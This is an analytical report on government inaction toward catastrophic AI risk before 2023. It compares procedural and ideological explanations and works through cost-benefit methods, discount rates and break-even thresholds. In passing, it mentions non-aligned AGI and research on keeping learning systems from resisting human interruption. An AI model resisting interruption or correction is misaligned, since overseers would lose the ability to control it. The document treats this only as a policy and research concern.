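# Evidence standards, policy instruments and government inaction on catastrophic AI risk before 2023

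## What governments did before 2023 and the two explanations for it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. The White House discussed this risk in print in 2016, and the British government did so in 2021. Over the same period, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union produced many AI strategies, guidance notes and draft laws, but almost nothing in them required anyone to act on catastrophic risk.

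There are two competing explanations for government inaction on catastrophic AI risk before 2023. The procedural explanation is that governments' ordinary appraisal methods and evidence standards, along with a shortage of workable measures, made it hard to act. The ideological explanation is that governments wanted innovation, free markets and a lead over rival countries, and gave procedure as their reason for not acting.

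### The official documents, 2016 to 2022

The American series began in October 2016 with the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which drew on five workshops and 161 public submissions. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published on 20 December, dealt with jobs. In February 2019 an executive order made American leadership in AI a policy goal. In November 2020 *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) set out how federal agencies should regulate with that goal in mind.

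British AI policy grew out of industrial policy. The University of Birmingham traces it to a 2017 report on growing the country's AI industry. An AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion followed in April 2018. The UK government then published its *National AI Strategy* (September 2021), and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022).

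The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) set three aims: industrial capacity, preparation for changes in work, and an ethical and legal framework. The Commission issued a white paper in February 2020 and proposed a binding law, the AI Act, on 21 April 2021, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). A European Parliament summary lists the law's objectives as safety, fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors and a single market.

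Growth and skills are themes throughout the series, and the main concerns are bias, privacy and product safety. None of these documents contained a binding measure aimed at catastrophic AI risk, though the British strategy came closest. In it, the UK government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people at every kind of mental work but has goals its makers did not intend. It promised to assess that risk, monitor progress, and work with defence and security staff to understand how to prevent catastrophe. The summary table listed this last task under "next 12 months and beyond".

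### How governments decide whether to act

A road-safety rule shows the usual steps. Suppose that a transport ministry wants every new lorry to carry automatic emergency brakes. Police records show that lorries running into the vehicle ahead kill 200 people a year. Trials show that the brakes prevent a quarter of these deaths, so the rule would save 50 lives a year once the whole fleet has them. If the ministry values the prevention of one death at £2 million, the yearly benefit is 50 × £2 million, or £100 million. Fitting the brakes to 40,000 new lorries a year at £1,000 each costs £40 million. Benefit exceeds cost by £60 million, and the rule goes ahead. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

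Evidence-based policy is the norm that governments should base their actions on tested evidence that a problem exists and that the remedy works. Here the police records provide evidence of the problem, and the trials provide evidence that the remedy works. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's expected gains and losses in money, adjusted for when they occur. The lorry sum leaves out that adjustment for simplicity.

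The ministry also needs a way to get the brakes fitted to lorries. New lorries need official approval before they can go on the road, and the ministry can refuse approval to any that lack the brakes. This power is a policy instrument, a concrete means by which government changes behaviour. Other instruments include licences, reporting duties, grants and export controls. The British government's list, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport reprinted in 2022, ranges from norms and self-regulation to statutory codes and primary legislation.

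Now suppose that the lorries have no driver and that none has yet travelled on a public road, so there are no police records of crashes. A ministry that requires evidence of harm before it restricts anything will allow the lorries on public roads and record the crashes that follow. A different ministry might follow the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. It would keep the lorries on closed tracks until the maker had shown that they were safe. This shifts the burden of proof from whoever wants the restriction to whoever wants to sell the lorries. But if driverless lorries turn out to crash less often than human drivers do, keeping them on closed tracks will lead to more deaths each year.

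### Three claims inside the procedural explanation

Catastrophic AI risk is speculative, more like the risk in the driverless lorry example than the one in the emergency brakes example. People infer it from argument, models or expert judgement, and there are no past occurrences from which to estimate its frequency. The procedural explanation of government inaction on such a risk consists of three claims, each of which can be true even if the others are false.

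The **appraisal claim** is that government appraisal could not handle the risk. The lorry calculation needs two numbers from experience, the 200 deaths and the share that the brakes prevent. For an AI catastrophe, both are missing. An appraisal of a proposed safeguard would then show definite costs but no figure for the benefits, and an analyst following the rules could not recommend it. The claim fails if analysts had methods that work without a known frequency, or if the rules allowed officials to proceed on a reasoned written case where numbers were lacking.

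**The evidence claim is that officials required evidence that did not exist.** In 2016 the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, recommended a version of this standard to the White House. Its submission advised that without "any quantifiable risk" of a runaway AI, officials should avoid alarming language about one. The submission is included in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a selection of the public submissions by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

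Officials did not always wait for a harm to happen. In December 2016, staff of the Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans who would lose out from AI-driven automation, most of which still lay ahead. But economists could reason from decades of data on earlier waves of automation. The evidence claim is therefore most plausible if it means that officials would act on a forecast only when something similar had happened before, and nothing similar to an AI catastrophe had. The claim fails if officials acted on other dangers that had no precedent, or if they had relevant evidence about AI and set it aside.

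**The instrument claim**, that no workable instrument was available, is wrong if taken literally. A research grant is an instrument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had offered four research topics he called "shovel ready" in a White House consultation. One was how to ensure that a learning system has no incentive to resist human interruption. In the same consultation, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that government should consider whether to limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger. British ministers also had powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which the government proposed to use against a few worrying actors in AI.

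The narrower claim is that governments could fund research and block some investments, but had no way to restrain the developers of the most dangerous systems in particular. Governments can't license developers without defining who needs a licence, or inspect them without something to measure. Whether governments had such a definition or measure before 2023 is easier to establish than what officials privately believed.

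Anyone who gives the instrument claim a lot of weight should give the appraisal claim less, because analysts can appraise only proposals that somebody has drafted. If no ministry drafted a licence for dangerous AI, no cost-benefit analysis ever rejected one, and the appraisal rules can have mattered only by discouraging officials from trying. The claims also have different practical implications. Faulty appraisal calls for new guidance to analysts, and a lack of evidence calls for research and testing. If the main obstacle was a lack of policy instruments, better evidence alone would have changed little.

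### The ideological explanation

The ideological explanation is compatible with good faith. A minister can sincerely believe that AI will make the country richer, that a rival will build it regardless, and that early rules stifle young industries. Officials who share those beliefs will demand stronger evidence for a restriction than for a subsidy, and may never notice that they do. On this view, their demand for evidence was sincere, but they made it selectively because of their prior commitments.

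Governments stated the commitment openly. The UK government said it intended to build the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". The European Commission cited "fierce global competition" and wanted public and private investment in AI to rise from an estimated €4–5 billion in 2017 to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020.

Statements like these establish a motive for inaction but do not show that it caused the inaction, since a government can want an industry to grow and still regulate it. The European Commission's communication accompanying the AI Act proposal gave equal weight to promoting AI and to its risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the proposed law banned some uses, such as systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques. An ideological explanation therefore has to account for why the EU was willing to ban some uses of AI but had no measure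 aimed at catastrophe. That explanation fits the British and American cases more easily.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because the people who wrote the procedures had reasons for writing them as they did. An appraisal rule that demands firm proof of harm may itself reflect ideology. Dates help a little. The executive order on regulatory review that Vought told agencies to follow dates from 1993, so enthusiasm for AI cannot have produced it, though a broader preference for markets over regulation might have.

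Other proposed causes include expert scepticism, low public concern, fear of ridicule or of alarming the public, and industry lobbying. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported scepticism among most AI researchers in 2016. President Obama described low public concern in an interview that the World Economic Forum (2016) quoted. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected a fear of alarming the public.

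### What each explanation predicts

If procedure caused the inaction, governments should have acted on other unproven risks wherever they had a policy instrument available, and on AI once evidence and instruments arrived. Confirming the first prediction would support only part of the procedural explanation. Cases in which governments acted against dangers that had never materialised would strengthen the claim that missing instruments held them back on AI, but weaken the claim that missing evidence did, because missing evidence did not stop them in those cases.

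If ideology caused the inaction, officials should have demanded stronger evidence of harms than of benefits, and the inaction should have continued after the missing evidence arrived. The Niskanen Center applied this kind of double standard in its submission. It asked for a quantifiable risk but described the benefits of advanced AI, including better screening for autism, as "on the horizon and potentially profound", and gave no figures for them in the passage that MIRI reproduced. The Niskanen Center is a think tank, not a government, but the European Commission also relied on forecasts when it described the gains. It cited a 2013 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that robots, self-driving vehicles and the automation of knowledge work could be worth between €6.5 trillion and €12 trillion a year by 2025.

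That evidence is only suggestive, because strategy papers are looser than regulatory appraisals and it is normal to ask for less proof before funding research than before forbidding a company to do something. A fair test would compare how the same officials, in the same kind of document, treated a claimed harm and a similarly uncertain claimed benefit.

It is hard to tell from timing alone which explanation is right. If a government starts to act on AI in the same year that new evidence appears, the procedural explanation may seem correct when the actual cause was a change of ministers or public alarm. Continued inaction after new evidence appears supports the ideological explanation only if that evidence meets a standard officials had set beforehand. Otherwise, a defender of the procedural explanation can always reply that the evidence is still too weak.

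Comparing AI with other risks does not always help to decide between the two explanations. Both allow for a programme to track asteroids, for example, because it threatens no industry that a government hopes to see grow. Better evidence comes from cases where a government took precautions against an unproven danger even though they were expensive for an industry it favoured.

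## How cost-benefit analysis treats a catastrophe that has never happened

American officials worked from Circular A-4, issued in September 2003 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major regulations. The circular set out how federal agencies should analyse a proposed rule, and OMB's 2020 memorandum on AI told agencies to follow it. British officials worked from the Treasury's Green Book, which covers public spending as well as regulation. Whether the appraisal claim holds depends largely on how these manuals allow an analyst to treat a danger that has never occurred.

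### From the problem to the comparison

Suppose that in 2022 an American agency wanted to license the companies that trained the most capable AI models. Its analyst would first have to show why private parties will not solve the problem themselves. This would be easy, because a company that causes a catastrophe bears only a fraction of the loss. Protection from catastrophe is also a public good, since people who pay nothing for it benefit as much as people who pay. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives this as a reason why markets will not supply it.

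The analyst would next need a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the licence. It would have to include how likely an AI catastrophe was and roughly when it might come. There were no past cases to count, and the published estimates were judgements that varied widely. According to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), the more basic problem is that analysts cannot yet list the events to which they would attach probabilities for the most capable AI systems. Regulators who assess a new drug, by contrast, already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they need only find out how often the drug causes it.

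Under OMB's 2003 circular, agencies could still analyse a risk whose frequency was unknown. They could fill gaps with structured expert judgement. Where the science was too unsettled even for that, they could present separate scenarios without saying how likely each was.

The third step is to set out the options. A real analyst would probably have stopped here, before considering probability, because Circular A-4 applies only to formal rules that an agency proposes, and no American agency had proposed a licence for AI developers. Such a licence would have neither carried out an explicit demand from Congress nor made a routine update to an older rule. According to Phillips-Robins, the first kind makes up about a third of agency rules, and the second makes up most of the rest.

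The analyst then estimates the effect of each option. In the lorry example, this figure came from the trials of automatic brakes. For the AI licence, the analyst needs the difference between the chance of catastrophe without the licence and the chance with it. Researchers who published odds of an AI catastrophe usually gave them for the world as a whole and rarely estimated how far a particular measure would lower them. Some measures might have raised the odds, for instance by driving developers to a country with laxer rules.

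Valuing the deaths in money is less of a problem. Agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum they assign to preventing one expected death, and derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

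The sixth step is discounting, which reduces future costs and benefits using a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At 7%, a benefit of $107 next year counts as $100 today.

Last, the analyst subtracts costs from benefits and compares the options. Circular A-4 does not automatically favour the option with the largest net benefit. When an important effect has no money value, the agency must use professional judgement to decide how much weight to give it, and explain why. The Green Book also allows for benefits that cannot be priced.

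The strict form of the appraisal claim is wrong for the United States, because analysts had methods that worked without a known frequency and the rules let officials proceed on a reasoned written case. A weaker form is correct, because the guidance did little to encourage anyone to use those methods on an unprecedented danger. In its comments on OMB's 2023 draft of a new circular, the legal research institute LawAI (2023) asked for wording to make clear that "important" effects include catastrophic threats of very low likelihood, which suggests that this was not already plain. The Supreme Court has also let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances, as Phillips-Robins notes.

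### How small a risk reduction would pay

The whole appraisal fits into one line:

net benefit = (reduction in probability × loss) ÷ (1 + r)^t − cost

Here r is the discount rate, t is the number of years until the benefit arrives, and the cost falls today. An analyst who does not know the reduction in probability can set the net benefit to zero and solve for it:

break-even reduction = cost × (1 + r)^t ÷ loss

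Break-even analysis calculates how large a risk reduction would have to be for a policy to repay its cost. OMB recommended it in its 2003 circular for cases where important effects were not quantified. The Green Book describes a similar measure, the "switching value", which is the value at which an uncertain input would change the recommendation.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would kill all 330 million people in the United States and that the appraisal values each life at $10 million. The loss would be 330 million × $10 million, or $3.3 quadrillion. A programme that costs $10 billion would then break even if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by about 3 in a million ($10 billion ÷ $3.3 quadrillion).

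A loss of $3.3 quadrillion is more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. No one could pay that sum, and the calculation does not assume that anyone would. The programme costs about $30 per person and cuts each person's chance of dying by 3 in a million. Someone who would pay $30 for that reduction values risk at the rate the appraisal assumes. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks of death, so applying it to a change of this size is closer to its proper use than the total suggests.

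If the benefit lies 30 years off, the threshold rises with the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Where officials used it | Break-even reduction for a $10 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| None (benefit at once) | – | 3 in a million |
| 2% | Circular A-4, 2023 version | 5.5 in a million |
| 3% | Circular A-4, 2003 version, lower rate | 7.4 in a million |
| 3.5% | Green Book | 8.5 in a million |
| 7% | Circular A-4, 2003 version, higher rate | 23 in a million |

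Discounting alone does not defeat the case for the programme, because even the highest rate in the table multiplies the threshold by less than eight. At every rate, an official would approve the programme if they thought it would cut the risk by one in ten thousand, and reject it if they thought it would achieve nothing. Discounting has a much larger effect over longer periods. If the benefit were a century away, a 7% rate would raise the threshold to about 0.26%, but most of the people who worried about AI expected the danger within decades.

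The British calculation gives a similar result. Valuing 67 million lives at £2 million each puts the loss at £134 trillion. If the benefit comes 30 years later and is discounted at 3.5% a year, a £1 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by about 21 in a million.

The risk reduction needed to justify a measure rises in proportion to its cost. A rule that delayed useful AI products might cost the economy $1 trillion in lost output. To justify that, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points if the benefit came at once, or 0.23 points if it came 30 years later, discounted at 7% a year. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% may find those reductions plausible. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would have to reject the rule if the benefit came later, because the required reduction is larger than the total risk. Research grants are therefore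 justified under a very wide range of beliefs about the risk, and restrictions on developers under a much narrower one.

In each case, analysts lacked a defensible estimate of how much a named option would reduce the risk. Officials can use break-even analysis to calculate how large that reduction must be, but not to determine whether the programme would achieve it.

### The discount rate and its allowance for catastrophe

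US agencies had to show their results at discount rates of both 7% and 3%. OMB based the 7% rate on the average return on private capital, reasoning that a regulation takes money away from investments that would have earned that much. The 3% rate reflected the return on long-term government bonds, a rough measure of how much people prefer to have money sooner.

OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023 and dropped the 7% discount rate. The National Law Review's *OIRA Intends Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis* gives the new default as 2.0%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the distant future. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* gives the default in the April draft as 1.7%.

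In 2025 the White House (2025) ordered OMB to revoke the revised circular and reinstate the September 2003 version. The same order introduced a ten-for-one rule, under which an agency that wants a new regulation must first identify ten old ones to remove. The 2023 version of Circular A-94, a separate manual that covers federal programmes rather than regulations, initially stayed in force. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, found this odd because it so closely resembled the circular just withdrawn. On 8 April 2025 Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, revoked that version too and restored the October 1992 text.

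The White House therefore changed the discount rate twice in two years, and each change moved the threshold for a programme like the one in the table by a factor of about four. Estimates of the risk itself differ by much more. The 2023 revision also came too late to affect the decisions this report covers.

In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury built its 3.5% discount rate from three parts: 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, 2% for expected growth in incomes, and 1% for catastrophic risk. The last part, which is unusual, is for the chance that some event will eliminate a project's benefits or radically change them. It covers wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project useless. The rate falls to 3% after 30 years and falls again after 75.

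An allowance of 1% a year, compounded over a century, implies a 63% chance that the benefits will not survive, which is far higher than most published estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe. The comparison is loose, because benefits can also be lost without a catastrophe, as when a road becomes obsolete. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government allowed only 0.1% a year for the possibility of human extinction.

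The Treasury used its allowance for catastrophic risk only to shrink future benefits. This part of the discount rate reduced the value of a benefit 30 years away by about a quarter. The allowance did not depend on what the government did, so analysts who followed the standard method treated catastrophe as a fixed background hazard. A policy that made catastrophe less likely ought to have lowered the allowance, which would have made every other long-lived public project worth slightly more. The standard method left out this gain and gave analysts no way to credit a policy with reducing catastrophic risk.

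### How security rules dealt with unknown attack probabilities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had to write costly rules against terrorism without knowing how likely the next attack was. In February 2003, OMB's *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* invited public comment on its guidelines for regulatory analysis, the management of emerging risks, and better analysis of rules on homeland security. The guidelines became Circular A-4 seven months later. OMB was therefore considering dangers with unknown probabilities while it wrote the circular, so it is hard to describe the circular as a method for routine hazards only.

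The new Department of Homeland Security came to rely on break-even analysis, for example in rules on identity documents at land borders. Its analysts described an attack, estimated the deaths and damage, and worked out how often a rule would have to prevent such an attack to cover its cost. In an invented example, a rule costs $200 million a year, and an attack would kill 300 people and destroy property worth $1 billion. At $10 million a life, the attack costs $4 billion, so the rule breaks even if it prevents one such attack every 20 years. If officials expect such an attack every five years without the rule, it has to prevent a quarter of them to break even.

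One weakness of the method that matters for AI is that the analyst chooses the scenario, and a worse scenario makes the rule look better. If the imagined attack costs $40 billion, the same rule needs to prevent only one every 200 years. If the loss is $3.3 quadrillion, the threshold is so low that supporters of almost any programme could claim it meets the threshold.

In the security cases, officials had some evidence to check the threshold against. They knew that people had crossed borders on false papers, intelligence agencies kept a count of plots, and there was a precedent for the losses. In 2016, an official who wanted to know whether AI safety grants would cut the risk by 3 in a million had no comparable evidence, but could have asked a panel of experts.

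The American government has also required insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues quote a 2024 request made under the federal terrorism insurance programme. It describes a car bomb that goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium-137 about ten kilometres downwind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, but not the probability of the attack. An agency could have written a similar scenario for AI, though it would have found it harder to specify the damage.

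### A calculation that includes AI

Shulman and Thornley did a full cost-benefit analysis of preventing global catastrophes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They wanted to show that governments should spend more on prevention even if they care only about people alive today.

The probabilities in this analysis come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. He has separately put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times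 the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then put together a set of measures, including vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the ten-year risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
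2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley chose assumptions unfavourable to their own case, and the benefit still exceeds the cost by more than half. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

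Most of the inputs were in print before 2023, including Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics and the government's value for a life, so officials could have done the same calculation without new economics. But the result depends on the figure of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support this figure by asking the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that all fit what we know about our own, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They do not derive it from evidence about each measure, and a sceptical reviewer in a finance ministry would probably not accept it for that reason.

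The AI part of the estimate is also the least certain. Shulman and Thornley call the AI probabilities "the most speculative", because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist and human-level AI does not. Ord reached his 10% by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of lasting disaster if it arrives. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or permanent loss of power, but in an earlier survey the answers had shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording of questions. The risk may also change over the century, and Shulman and Thornley concede that the worst of the danger from AI may be more than a decade away.

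Spending on pandemic prevention can be justified by the record of past pandemics, even without counting the risk of an engineered one. Pandemics as damaging as Covid-19 occur about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A programme that cut the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. Spending on AI risk can't be justified in the same way, because no smaller AI disaster has happened often enough to support a similar calculation.

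AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the itemised total of about $320 billion, and the 0.1 points apply to the whole set, so the calculation contains no separate result for AI. On the same assumptions, the $10 billion would repay itself if it lowered the ten-year risk of catastrophe by about 15 in a million. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of roughly 1% over ten years, of which the money would have to remove about one part in 700. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the spending could still be worthwhile, but it would have to remove about 15% of the risk, which is a lot to expect of a research programme. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, the programme would not repay its cost even if it removed the risk completely.

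The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, hold that it is misleading to describe nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" in terms of probabilities. Phillips-Robins replies that governments cannot avoid making such a judgment, because a government that does nothing is acting as if the expected benefit of action were smaller than the cost. This is a good argument against treating inaction as neutral, but it does not make anyone's guess at the probability reliable. A probability that merely describes a decision an official has already made adds nothing to the appraisal.

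### When the expected loss has no limit

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis fails entirely for some risks. As Phillips-Robins explains, the argument starts from an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that a doubling of carbon dioxide had a 90% chance of warming the planet by between two and five degrees. This leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. Nobody knows which distribution the possible outcomes follow. If it is a normal distribution, or bell curve, there is little chance of warming above six degrees. If it has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, the chance of warming above ten degrees is more than 1%.

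The shape of the probability distribution matters because an expected loss adds up every possible loss, each multiplied by its probability. In an endless series of disasters, each ten times as bad as the one before, the total depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. If each disaster is a hundred times as rare as the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the sum, and the total is finite. If each is only five times as rare, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

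Weitzman showed that assumptions economists commonly make can lead to an infinite expected loss from catastrophe, a result he called the dismal theorem. Economists assume that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, and in the usual formula the hurt becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Limited data also leave them unsure how widely outcomes can vary. This uncertainty can fatten the tail of the probability distribution so much that the chance of near-total ruin shrinks more slowly than the hurt grows. The expected loss is then infinite, so under cost-benefit analysis society should give up almost everything it has to remove even a tiny risk.

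William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard models of climate and the economy, replied that the theorem holds only if the probability distribution's tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption falls. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. He also doubted that the second condition describes real preferences. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, and no government spends without limit to protect its citizens from asteroids.

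Phillips-Robins likewise thinks an infinite loss implausible, because extinction sets a floor to how bad things can get. The result then depends on where the analyst puts the floor. The illustrative loss of $3.3 quadrillion used for AI is one such floor, and with it the $10 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 3 in a million. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum cost of human extinction, which raises the required reduction to 17 in a million. The difference matters less than it might seem, because an official who could not defend an estimate of 17 in a million could not have defended one of 3 in a million either.

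Taken literally, the dismal theorem would have justified spending far more on AI risk than anyone proposed, so it gave officials no reason to leave AI out of cost-benefit analysis. It does show that the result of such an analysis can depend mainly on the extreme end of the distribution of outcomes, where analysts know least.

Even a finite cost for extinction may justify too much. Before physicists switched on certain particle accelerators, some scientists suggested there was a tiny chance that one would create a strange form of matter and destroy the Earth. If the cost assigned to extinction is high enough, the formula would forbid the accelerator because of that suggestion alone. Phillips-Robins answers that an analyst should trust a claim less when its promised benefit is enormous and the evidence for it is thin. Most public programmes have moderate effects, so an estimate that one would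 save billions of lives probably contains a mistake. He would have agencies do the calculation and also make a case in words that doesn't depend on it. This is a sensible safeguard, and the 2003 circular already allowed it.

### Several catastrophes at once

In all these calculations, the analyst considers one programme at a time and approves it if the benefit exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2014) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that this rule can fail when the catastrophes are large. They measure the benefit as willingness to pay, which is the largest share of its consumption that society would permanently give up to remove a threat, and the cost as the permanent tax on consumption needed to fund the removal.

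A society's willingness to pay to remove several threats is not the sum of what it would pay to remove each one alone. It might give up 40% of its consumption to remove any one of three threats, but it cannot give up 120% to remove all of them. The model instead adds up a quantity whose formula depends on how strongly people dislike risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common setting, the formula is w ÷ (1 − w), where w is the willingness to pay. This gives 0.67 for a threat with w = 40%. Three such threats total 2, which corresponds to a willingness to pay of 67% to remove all three.

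An example with invented numbers shows how the simple rule goes wrong. Society faces two threats and would pay 40% to remove either one, and each costs 30% to remove, so both pass the usual test. But once society has paid to remove the first, removing the second is worth only about 29% of what remains, because further sacrifices hurt a poorer society more. The second still costs 30%, so the best policy is to remove only one threat.

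Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three threats. Removing the first has a benefit far above its cost, while removing either of the others has a benefit only somewhat above its cost. The best policy is to remove the second and third and leave the first alone, even though the first is the one to remove if society can remove only one, and removing all three is better than removing only the first. An analyst who started with the most attractive project and worked down the list would not find this policy.

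In the model, other dangers can also raise the amount that society should pay to remove any one of them, provided that people are sufficiently averse to risk. Those dangers lower expected future consumption, which makes each further loss more painful. An appraisal of AI that ignored nuclear war and pandemics could therefore understate the benefit of acting on AI.

None of this would have changed the cost-benefit conclusion about measures proposed before 2023. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the usual rule works when projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. Ten billion dollars is less than 0.05 percent of annual US output. Their findings would matter for a long halt to AI development, which could cost a noticeable share of future consumption and would compete with equally large efforts against other threats.

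### Economists on AI risk since 2024

Economists began to study AI risk seriously only after 2022. In 2025 the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared it with Covid-19. He calculated that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI over the next decade at least that high. If they are right, similar spending on AI safety could be worthwhile. The comparison uses a sacrifice people actually made instead of a theoretical value of life, but it still depends on the experts' probability estimates and assumes that spending on AI safety would reduce the risk.

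In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled how to regulate a technology that transforms the economy but may also cause damage. They found that the best taxes and rules depend on whether the damage passes certain thresholds. Carpenter and colleagues object that someone must first estimate the damage, and they ask whether policymakers could ever do so before the harm occurred.

They propose dividing the work between two groups. One writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and the chances to intervene. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates a probability and a loss for each story, and decision-makers combine the results. In the simplest model, events occur at random at some average rate, and the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. The expected loss is the average number of events in that period multiplied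 by the average loss per event. As the writers produce more stories, the underwriters can price events that nobody had imagined before.

This process addresses the baseline step, where the analyst in 2022 had no list of events to work from. It helps less with estimating the effect of each option, although a story that includes the points at which someone could have intervened at least gives an official something specific to evaluate. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain pessimists too, since an implausible story looks weaker once somebody has to write it out in full. But underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes, and it is unclear why their guesses should be much better than those of the researchers whom officials already distrusted.

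### Whether any government ran the numbers before 2023

In September 2022 Phillips-Robins wrote that no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI. This is one researcher's finding, and it covers only published assessments of regulations, so internal or classified studies may exist. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its proposed AI Act estimated companies' compliance costs but put no value on a lower chance of catastrophe. The British government promised that same year to assess the long-term risk of advanced AI, but it published no appraisal of measures against that risk before 2023. The lack of any such analysis fits the instrument claim at least as well as the weak version of the appraisal claim, since an agency that has drafted no measure has nothing to appraise.

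Phillips-Robins found the same gap for pandemic mitigation, where regulators had not published an assessment of the risk either. Pandemics have happened many times, their costs are well known, and governments had vaccines, stockpiles and laboratory rules to choose from, so the absence of past AI catastrophes cannot be the whole reason regulators never published an assessment for AI. He offers explanations that apply to both risks: people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have not lived through, and voters do not reward politicians who spend money now to prevent a disaster decades away.

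## How official rules on AI demanded evidence of identifiable harm

Officials run a cost-benefit analysis only after they have decided that a problem might need a rule. Three documents shaped that earlier decision for AI: an American memorandum of November 2020, a British policy paper of July 2022, and the impact assessment for the European Union's proposed AI Act of April 2021. Passages in each would stop a proposal about catastrophic AI risk before any cost-benefit analysis began.

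A passage in an official document on AI can exclude a concern in two ways. It can apply an evidence test, which excludes the concern because nobody has shown that the danger is real, or a scope exclusion, which leaves out that kind of concern regardless of the evidence. For example, a ministry that waits for police records of driverless-lorry crashes is applying an evidence test. If its safety rules covered only vehicles with a driver, they would have to be rewritten to include driverless lorries, however many crashes had been recorded.

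If officials could have acted under the same text once they had conclusive evidence, the obstacle was evidence; otherwise, it was the rule's scope. Only evidence tests directly support the procedural explanation's claim that officials required evidence that did not exist, because drafters can leave a subject out of a rule for many reasons besides a lack of evidence.

### The American memorandum

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, addressed memorandum M-21-06 to every federal department and agency. It covers AI developed and used outside the federal government and focuses on "narrow" AI, which learns to do specialised tasks within a particular domain.

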